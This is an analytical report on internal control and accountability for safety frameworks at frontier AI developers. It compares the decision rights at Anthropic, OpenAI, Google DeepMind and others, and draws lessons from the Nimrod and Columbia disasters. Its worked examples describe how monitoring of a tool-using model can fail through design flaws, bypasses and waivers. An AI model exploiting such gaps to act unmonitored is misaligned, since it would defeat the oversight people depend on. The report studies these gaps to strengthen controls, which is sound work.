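# Internal control and managers' accountability for safety frameworks at frontier AI developers

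## What is internal control, and why does a safety framework need it?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards and decisions a model's dangerous capabilities require. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

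Internal control is the set of processes an organisation uses to make it reasonably likely that it meets its objectives and follows its own rules. The subject is much older than AI safety frameworks, and much of its theory grew out of efforts to keep company accounts reliable. It matters to AI safety because a developer can publish a sensible framework and then not follow it, through haste or confusion as easily as through bad faith.

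### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework centers on capability thresholds, each describing something a model might be able to do that would create a severe risk. For each threshold, the developer sets safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or limits on who may use it. Decision rules then forbid release, or further development, until the safeguards are in place.

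In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

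The fullest comparison of these documents is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In December 2025 METR counted twelve developers with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By then, twenty companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from a May 2024 summit in Seoul and include a promise to publish a framework. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had not yet published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

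All twelve documents describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve also address accountability. However, METR counts mere intentions to set up oversight as accountability, so this shows only that every company has written about the subject.

Outside assessors have found the promises hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the same number of frameworks, found commitments so vague that readers struggle to tell whether the company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would still score only 54 per cent, three times the median score. By the next summer, five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks. These sometimes lacked clear decision-making authority and genuinely independent audits, according to the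 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology.

Suppose a developer's framework allows a model past the cyber threshold to use tools, which means running code or browsing the web, only while a monitoring system records what it does. To enforce this rule, an engineer has to build a check into the software that starts a session with the model, so that the software withholds the tools unless monitoring is on. The check has to keep working after the next rewrite of that software. And if an employee bypasses the check to save time, someone else has to find out.

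### COSO's five components

The standard account of internal control comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five professional associations in accounting, auditing and finance. COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) defines internal control as a process that the board, managers and other staff carry out to give reasonable assurance that the organisation will achieve its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. The process includes manuals and forms, but COSO emphasises what people do at every level of the organisation.

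Internal control is used mainly in financial reporting. COSO issued the first edition of its internal control framework in 1992, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission later accepted it for the statements on internal control that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires (FM magazine, *Newly released COSO framework a fresh look at internal control*, 2013). The aim in financial reporting is narrow. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes it as reasonable assurance that a public company's financial statements are reliable and follow accounting rules.

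COSO's text covers much more than accounting and applies to any type of organisation, including government bodies. A safety framework fits into it a little awkwardly, because COSO's compliance objectives concern laws and regulations. A purely voluntary promise about monitoring therefore belongs with operations, where it has to be weighed against targets for cost and speed. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR excerpts, changes that for large developers by requiring them to comply with the frameworks they publish.

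COSO divides internal control into five components and spells these out in 17 principles. The control environment, which has five of those principles, consists of the standards that leaders set, the assignment of authority, and the incentives people face. At an AI developer, one such incentive is the pay of the person who heads a training run. If that pay depends only on the launch date, an engineer who delays a launch because monitoring is down will soon learn that the company cares little about its monitoring rule.

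Under its framework, Microsoft assesses risk by using deeper tests to sort a model's capability in each tracked area into low, medium, high or critical, and it chooses safeguards accordingly. Risk assessment has four principles. The first requires objectives clear enough for people to identify the risks to those objectives. A vague threshold does not meet this requirement. Another principle requires the organisation to watch for changes that could disrupt its controls. That is a heavy demand in this industry. METR's *Published company policies*, for example, lists five revisions of Anthropic's policy after version 2.2, the version in METR's comparison.

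Control activities, such as the check on tool access, are actions that reduce risk. They include approvals, verifications and automated checks. The check on tool access should normally be designed with what COSO describes as segregation of duties, so that the engineer who wants the session to start cannot also waive the check.

The fourth component is information and communication. Suppose evaluators find that a new version of the model has crossed the cyber threshold, but nobody updates the launch software, which still lists the model as below it. The software will not require monitoring. Every part of the check works, but the model gets its tools without monitoring because one team's finding did not reach another team's system.

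COSO's last component, monitoring activities, consists of evaluating the controls themselves, continuously or at intervals, and promptly reporting any deficiency to the people who can correct it, including senior management and the board where appropriate. This is different from monitoring a model. Anthropic has committed to third-party audits, which would be periodic evaluations. The Future of Life Institute lists that commitment among the company's strengths.

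The 17 principles serve as a strict test of internal control. Each component and each relevant principle must be "present", meaning that it is part of the system's design, and "functioning", meaning that it continues to operate in practice. The components must also work together. If any one principle has a major deficiency, the organisation cannot conclude that its internal control is effective. For example, a developer with excellent capability tests would fail if nobody were accountable for acting on the results.

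Internal control can fail even when it has been assessed as effective. COSO lists several reasons, including poor judgement, simple error, collusion and managers' ability to override controls. Override is a particular problem for safety frameworks, because the executives who can enforce a framework can usually also set it aside. "Reasonable" assurance is also harder to accept here than in accounting, because a company can restate its accounts after an error but cannot undo the theft of model weights.

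COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies the same five components and 17 principles to AI. It recommends that each AI tool or platform have a named owner who has the authority to make changes and is accountable for the outcome, and it says that assigning ownership without capability makes failure more likely. The guidance is aimed more at organisations that use AI systems in their operations than at those that build frontier models.

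### The parts of a single control

A control, in the singular, is one specific action or mechanism that prevents or detects a failure. The check on tool access is preventive because it acts before the model has tools. A nightly search of the logs for sessions that ran without monitoring would be a detective control, which finds the failure afterwards.

Each control needs a control owner, the named person who must keep it working and who answers for it if it fails. A line manager runs the work that creates the risk, here the head of the training run, who wants the model to have tools. The control owner might be that line manager, an engineer who reports to them, or a member of a separate safety team. This choice determines who can stop the run and who is blamed if it goes wrong.

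A control has design effectiveness if it would achieve its purpose when people carried it out as described. It has operating effectiveness if people did carry it out as described over a given period. Suppose the check confirms only that the monitoring system is running, not that it is receiving data from this particular session. The design would then be at fault, because the check could be carried out as described every time and still let an unmonitored model onto the internet.

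Now suppose the developer fixes the check, but engineers bypass it in 6 of 200 launches in March because a deadline is near. The check is now well designed but is not operating consistently. An outsider who read only the published framework would discover neither the design flaw nor the bypasses. A review of the software might reveal the flaw, but finding the bypasses would require the records of the 200 launches.

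Auditors call faults in internal control deficiencies. *AU-C 265 Communicating Internal Control Related Matters Identified in an Audit*, a US auditing standard, defines two kinds, and its definitions apply to safety with little change. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing or would not meet its objective even if it worked as designed. A deficiency in operation exists when a well-designed control does not work as designed, or when the person who performs it lacks the necessary authority or competence.

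That last condition is easy to overlook. If a junior engineer checks before each launch that monitoring is on but has no authority to stop a launch when it is off, the control is deficient, even in a month when every launch passes the check.

A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, serious enough to create a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement in the accounts will not be prevented or corrected in time. Because the definition requires only a reasonable possibility, a company can have a material weakness in a year when its accounts contain no error. Several small deficiencies can also add up to a material weakness. Under a safety framework, for example, a gap in the check on tool access might be tolerable while the nightly log search works, but if the log search is also off, a model could act unobserved for months.

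The term "internal control" applies to safety only by analogy, because its legal definition concerns financial reporting. A developer that wanted to use the idea would first have to decide which failures of its framework count as material. Safety also has no general counterpart to the outside check that *AS 2201* provides in finance. Under that standard, issued by the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, an independent auditor examines management's assessment of its controls over financial reporting.

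### The Three Lines Model

COSO sets out what has to be in place but lets each organisation decide how to divide the work. Many use the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for auditors who work inside organisations. The first line does the work and manages its risks. The second line sets standards, contributes expertise, and supports, monitors and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, examines the other two and reports to the board.

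For the check on tool access, the head of the training run, in the first line, would have to make sure that no session starts without the check. A safety team in the second line would specify what the monitoring must record and question any request for an exception. Internal audit would sample past launches, compare their logs with the specification and report its findings to the board.

Each line is more independent of management than the one before it. Internal auditors make no management decisions, and they do not give assurance on activities that they run or have recently run. The board, not the chief executive, is responsible for hiring and firing their head. Second-line specialists may also report directly to the board, and the law sometimes requires this in regulated banks. But in the IIA's view they are never fully independent of management, because their advice and challenge form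 part of management's decisions. A safety team's confirmation that a safeguard works is therefore useful, but it is not independent assurance.

The idea is older than the IIA's version. *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history by the risk software vendor Protecht, reports that by 2003 the UK's financial regulator had noticed many firms using "three lines of defence". The IIA took up the phrase in a 2013 position paper. According to the wording quoted by the governance writer Norman Marks in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the first line was management control, the second was the risk and compliance functions that management had set up, and the third was independent assurance.

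In 2020 the IIA dropped the word "defence", explaining that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves (IIA, 2020). More fundamentally, the revised model places both the first and second lines within management and treats the lines as roles rather than departments, so one team or even one person can hold both a first-line and a second-line role. It also has all the roles operating at once, whereas the older image suggested successive barriers.

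The image of walls could lead a manager to let a problem through, assuming that the risk department, as the next wall, would stop it. Under the 2020 text, however, responsibility for managing risk remains with the first line, even where specialists in the second line answer to the board.

On July 8, 2026, the IIA replaced the 2020 paper with a new statement, addressed mainly to boards (IIA, *Statements of Position*). The new statement keeps the core structure and says more about accountability and independence (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*). In the new wording, the first line owns the risks and is responsible for designing and operating controls (also quoted in Marks).

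The model is popular, but Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, found no high-quality study of whether it helps organisations keep risk at an acceptable level. He cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75 per cent said their organisation followed the model. There is some evidence that internal audit by itself is beneficial. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit, though perceived risk is a subjective measure and the sample is small.

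The model still helps a frontier developer sort out the jobs that a published policy leaves unassigned. A safety framework states what should happen, but not who makes it happen, who checks that it did, or who is accountable if it did not.

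## Who decides, and who can say no, at each developer?

Published frameworks set out in some detail who decides whether to release a model. At OpenAI the chief executive decides, and at Anthropic the chief executive shares the decision with one other officer. It is harder to find out who could stop a chief executive from acting on a wrong decision, and whether that person would hear of it in time.

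### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026. It centers on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each one describes what the company's models can do, which safeguards are in place, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risk and draft the report. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. Once they approve the report, they must promptly share it, with their decision and the internal comments, with the board and the Long-Term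 Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to protect the company's mission.

The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer, and no rule on who appoints the officer or who can remove them. If the chief executive can do both, they can overcome the officer's refusal by replacing the officer.

The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report in one situation, when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is Anthropic's term for the argument that its model adds little danger because competitors already offer similar ones. The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer the interpreter of its terms, so one of the two people whose decision might need approval also has a large say in whether the argument's role was major enough to require it.

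Anthropic can release a model between Risk Reports. If it finishes a much more capable model a month after publishing a report, the Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve the release, and Anthropic has to publish an analysis of the new model's risks when it deploys the model publicly. However, the duty to notify the board and the Trust promptly applies to Risk Reports, not to individual releases. Between reports, the policy entitles the Trust to regular briefings and the board to quarterly updates on suspected breaches, but neither amounts to notice of a particular release. If Anthropic deploys a high-risk model only internally, the model may be in use for months before the next Risk Report, which must explain how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

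Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, interprets it, approves releases under it, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, and oversees whether it gets enough staff and money. In accounting terms, this is a problem with segregation of duties, because the officer cannot independently check their own approvals. Anthropic partly compensates by letting staff report suspected breaches to an executive outside the officer's chain of command and by commissioning an outside review of its procedures about once a year.

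An officer who wants to refuse a release also needs a rule to point to, and Anthropic now has fewer of these. Before version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, the company promised to put safeguards in place whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It still commits to delaying development or deployment if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, or if every relevant competitor can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to restore its earlier commitments on pausing. The change gives more power to the people who make the judgement, because a colleague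 can no longer answer them by citing a fixed condition.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders

The Trust's main power is over directors. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and it should have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, so outside investors now own part of the company but cannot outvote the founders on these matters.

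On paper, the founders' majority does not give them a majority of the board. According to the blogger thezvi's close reading of the share prospectus, a single Class F share carries the founders' 50.1 per cent however many new shares the company issues, while a separate class exists only so that the Trust can elect its directors. Employees hold another class, which votes on special matters. The blogger concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will gain control only when enough founders have left. This is one commentator's reading of a complicated document, but if it is right, the Trust's majority on the board depends on either the founders or the employees declining to overrule it.

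Control over directors is a slow way to stop a release. The trustees would have to learn of the danger, persuade or replace the directors they had appointed, and rely on those directors to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on a question such as releasing a dangerous model. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

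The scaling policy gives the Trust some quicker tools. Since version 3.2, from April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval when choosing reviewers. The board must also consult the Trust before changing the policy, but it does not need the Trust's consent. The Trust's veto over releases that rely on marginal risk exists only in this voluntary policy, so the board could remove it over the Trust's objections.

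### OpenAI

OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company compiles its capability test results in a Capabilities Report and sends it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it recommends safeguards. A separate Safeguards Report covers how severe harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk that would remain.

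The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. It has to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, which set out how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model. But it cannot delay a release by withholding its view, because OpenAI's leadership can decide without it. The framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

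The Future of Life Institute recommends removing leadership's ability to override the group. This would give a safety objection force when a launch date is close. But it would also make the group part of the decision, and the chief executive could later point to its consent if something went wrong. The veto would also have little effect if the chief executive still chose the group's members and could decline to reappoint them after a year.

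The release of Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model in the autumn of 2026, strained these arrangements. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first to do so. Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard, because OpenAI had expected to update the text before it had a model at that level. OpenAI set out the required safeguards in the same announcement as the designation, so it decided what would count as safe enough when a particular model was already waiting. A committee can still write a good standard in those conditions, but it will know which requirements would delay the product.

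OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, Constantin (2026) reported on August 18 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered the original text, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. In November, Stokel-Walker still described the arrangement in version 2, in which the group recommends and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate decides.

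It is less clear who now prepares the evidence. In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it deserves some caution. If it is correct, senior decision-makers' powers may be unchanged, but different people now write the reports they receive.

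Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, a model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal deployment and another to move to external deployment. During research, the main protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach. For internal deployment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

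These gates improve on a single decision at launch, since a model can do damage inside a company long before any customer uses it. But authority at each gate is less clearly divided than the word "review" suggests. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews every deployment in scope. Under the new wording, results "may be" reviewed with the group, with oversight from a board committee. If OpenAI means this literally, somebody below the group now decides which cases it sees, and the company has not identified that person.

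### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, can overrule the chief executive. It belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the commercial company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. OpenAI's update for the Paris AI summit described the committee as able to delay a release (OpenAI, 2025). A memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general later made this power explicit and broadened it, in October 2025. The committee can require changes to safety procedures, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker).

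The committee's power to say no is the strongest formal one at either company. It does not depend on the framework's thresholds, so a chief executive cannot defeat it by showing that the model passed every test. Because OpenAI agreed to it with the attorney general as part of its corporate restructuring, the company cannot remove it simply by editing its own framework. The committee still needs enough information, early enough, to use this power. OpenAI gives it oversight of leadership's decisions under the framework, but has not published what documents the committee receives before a release or how long it has to read them.

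OpenAI's history shows that people may hold a formal power without being able to use it effectively. The board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, but an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors brought him back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal.

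The crisis showed that staff and investors can undo a decision that directors had the legal right to make, though it did not test a safety veto. The Trust at Anthropic would face the same problem if it tried to replace directors during a dispute with popular founders. Halting one model is a smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and employees may accept it more easily. But a committee that blocked a major launch would still be holding back a product that colleagues had worked on for months and that shareholders expected to bring in revenue.

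The committee's independence matters for the same reason. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax and non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some steps to limit this risk. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. Aprill also thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have had the non-profit mainly hand out charitable grants.

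### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind relies on councils to make these decisions. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Version 2, from February 2025, added alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind prepares a response plan, which a corporate governance body reviews and approves. For a general release, a governance body must also accept the safety case, the argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

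The framework names three councils as examples of such a body: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It does not specify which of them would decide on a given model or whether a senior executive could overrule that decision, and it gives no role to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. This vagueness matters more as the framework covers more risks. According to METR's summary, version 3.0 covers harmful manipulation and misaligned models as well as weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, and it is not obvious that the same council should judge all of them.

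The 2025 frameworks of the other three developers give less detail on decision rights, though later revisions may have changed this. At Meta, research or product leads review the assessment of remaining risk, and a leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that decision-making authority at Meta remained unclear. That judgment is fair, because the framework does not name the members of the leadership team.

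xAI wrote that it intended to appoint risk owners for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. This is closer to the language of internal control than anything in the longer frameworks. But the same index found that xAI had not specified how crossing a threshold leads to mitigation, so an owner would have a subject to look after without a defined action to take.

At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for the AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving the assessments with a recommendation. Microsoft also places its framework under its ordinary internal audit and board oversight.

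### Who owns the safeguards?

The table sets out who holds each job. "Not public" means that the published texts leave the point open.

| Developer | Writes the risk assessment | Recommends | Decides | Can override | What the board receives | Named owner of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal subject experts | No separate body; staff and some outsiders comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise not public | Risk Report, decision and internal comments, after approval | None; the officer is responsible for the whole policy |
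| OpenAI | Not public | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Safety and Security Committee | Committee has oversight; what it sees before a release is not public | None; the advisory group oversees the framework |
| Google DeepMind | Not public | Not public | A governance council | Not public | Not public | None |
| Meta | Not public | Research or product leads review | A leadership team | Not public | Not public | None |
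| xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Risk owners intended for each area; their posts are not public |
| Microsoft | Not public | Author of the recommendation not public | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Not public | General board oversight; details not public | None |

None of the six developers names a line manager as the owner of a particular safeguard. Meta comes closest to involving line managers, but its research and product leads review an assessment rather than keep a safeguard running. At Amazon, which is not one of the six, "the development team" applies safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, according to the passage of its framework that METR quotes. That puts the work in the first line, though a whole team is harder to hold to account than one manager.

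In Anthropic's policy, the company as a whole makes most of the promises. For example, it promises to maintain its classifier guards, which are filters that block dangerous requests, and to collect logs of all critical development work. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees these promises, but a reader cannot tell who is responsible for noticing if the logs stop arriving.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its most legally focused document, has the same gap. OpenAI (2026) published this second framework on May 28 to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new framework assigns responsibility to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European code of practice. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides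 on deployment. A regulator may well need to know which company to pursue, but people inside that company have to keep a monitoring system switched on.

Developers could reply that such detail doesn't belong in a public policy because people change jobs, a list of who runs which security control would help attackers, and internal documents may already assign every safeguard to someone. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters in August that the company had "requirements and expectations for safe development" that vary with the level of risk (eWeek). This hints that managers may have duties that the published framework leaves out.

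The reply is more convincing for names than for posts. OpenAI already publishes a list of the posts whose holders may propose changes to its governance framework, including the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness and the Chief Information Security Officer. It could, without revealing much, publish a similar list of the posts responsible for keeping each safeguard working. Such a list would matter most where a safeguard uses a lot of resources. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, and the head of a training run has a reason to want that capacity back. The Preparedness Framework makes leadership responsible for resourcing safeguards in general, but it does not specify which manager must defend the monitoring when a deadline is close.

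## What happens when managers leave safety to a separate team?

When no line manager has to defend a safeguard, looking after it tends to fall to a safety team. This arrangement risks paper compliance, even if it seems sensible given the team's expertise and the other demands on the head of a training run. Paper compliance means producing the documents a rule requires without changing the work the rule exists to govern.

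### How a rule turns into paperwork

Suppose the chief executive adopts a rule that a model past the cyber threshold may use tools only while a monitoring system records what it does, and hands the rule to the safety team. The head of the training run now thinks of monitoring as that team's job. But the safety team depends on the engineers who maintain the launch software, and they report to the head of the run, who sets their priorities.

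If the monitoring system breaks during a busy week, a separate safety team can object, but it doesn't control the schedule, the computing budget or anybody's bonus. To pause the training run, it has to persuade an executive to accept a definite delay to avoid a possible harm. A team in that position learns to object selectively, and it often settles for something that doesn't require stopping the run, such as a signed form confirming that monitoring is in place.

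Completing the form then becomes the goal. The safety team can count forms, and the head of the run can sign one in a minute, but neither has much reason to check whether the recordings contain anything. An engineer who checks and finds that half the sessions left no logs creates work for everyone, and it isn't obvious who should do it.

Sooner or later somebody needs to launch over a weekend with monitoring down, and the safety team grants a two-day waiver. Nothing bad happens, so the next waiver is easier to grant. By summer, launching without monitoring no longer seems unusual to anyone. Each waiver may have looked reasonable by itself, but the lack of an accident is weak evidence that the waivers were safe. If the failure is rare, a few dozen unmonitored launches would probably go by without an accident anyway.

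Meanwhile the chief executive reads a monthly summary that lists the safeguard as complete. The summary correctly reports that the forms were filled in, but to learn what happens in practice, the chief executive would have to ask someone to open the logs of a few recent sessions. When the summary shows no problems, there seems to be no reason to ask. This can happen even when everyone involved is honest and cares about safety.

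Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them. Having these structures brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. Where the structure and the work conflict, the organisation keeps both by "decoupling" them. The department stays on the organisation chart, the work goes on as before, and people trust one another to do their jobs instead of inspecting the work. On this theory, a developer that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework would have a reason to publish one even if the framework never changed a training run. Meyer and Rowan did not measure how often decoupling happens.

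Michael Power, an accounting scholar, extended the argument to auditors. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described auditing as partly a ritual. Auditors often examine an organisation's system of control instead of the activity itself, because the system leaves records they can inspect. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit, and outsiders then take comfort from the audit but learn little about the work. For example, an auditor who sampled the monitoring forms would find every signature in place, but the signatures would not show how well the monitoring was done.

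In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) explain why such activity can survive even when it protects nobody. They use "safety work" to mean activities whose main purpose is managing safety, and "safety of work" to mean the actual prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance. It may help to prevent injuries, but it also serves other purposes, such as showing outsiders that the organisation takes safety seriously. A form that reassures a regulator is therefore useful to the company even if the logs are empty.

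*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that, in their daily work, safety professionals concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety to others and the social side of safety. They found it harder to change physical conditions within their organisation. They often could not state what a task was supposed to achieve, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. These findings match the first steps of the account well, although an ethnography cannot establish how common the problem is.

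### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped, most likely during air-to-air refuelling, and touched a very hot pipe. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in the UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints his executive summary.

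Regulations from 2002 required a safety case for every type of military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. On an organisation chart, this arrangement appears sound because it includes a technical expert, a responsible customer and an outside check.

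The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the task and supervised that person poorly. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in it, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The hazard that destroyed Nimrod XV230 was among them. At handover meetings in 2004 the company nevertheless gave the impression it had finished the job. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them. The project team later rated the fire hazard as tolerable. Its leader had failed to follow processes he had introduced himself, according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*.

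Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have caught the danger and prevented the loss. He already knew which hazard had proved fatal, and hindsight makes the right answer look easier than it was. But even without hindsight, anyone who opened the reports in 2004 could have seen that large parts of the analysis were unfinished.

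Of the ten people he criticised by name, three worked at BAE Systems, three in the project team and two at QinetiQ. The other two had run the defence logistics organisation while it was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent. The case is therefore a poor example of operating managers leaving safety to a specialist team, because the people who flew and repaired the aircraft were never responsible for the safety work, and the independent adviser didn't do the part it was given.

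To address both problems, Haddon-Cave wanted front-line maintainers and operators to have a major role in drawing up safety cases, which would no longer be outsourced to industry. He also wanted the regulator to own a single risk document for each aircraft, and an independent authority to oversee airworthiness. According to UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and set up a new regulator in April 2010. The four it rejected included his proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", a name he hoped would remind their writers to look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none.

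He still called safety cases invaluable in 2017 and didn't want to abolish them. He also acknowledged that the complaints about them were old. A former railway inspector had told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors chased paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground. Consultants to the same inquiry thought that employees who helped to write a safety case would feel it was theirs and be more committed to it.

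### Columbia and the waiver problem

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing and damaged its heat protection. NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that, in practice, the programme's safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do that analysis.

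The Board expected to find NASA's safety organisation deeply involved at every level of shuttle management, but did not. The safety organisation relied on the shuttle programme for its resources, which made it hard to challenge the programme over cost or schedule. John Logsdon, a member of the Board, said in PBS's *Columbia report background* that the shuttle programme's own budget and workforce had each shrunk by 40 per cent during the 1990s.

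Shuttles hit by foam on earlier flights had returned safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote most of one chapter of the Board's report, calls the result "normalization of deviance". According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she argues that people gradually came to regard an anomaly as normal. They had done the same with the behaviour of rubber seals in cold weather before the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The waivers for unmonitored launches in the example above would work in the same way, with each uneventful launch helping to justify the next.

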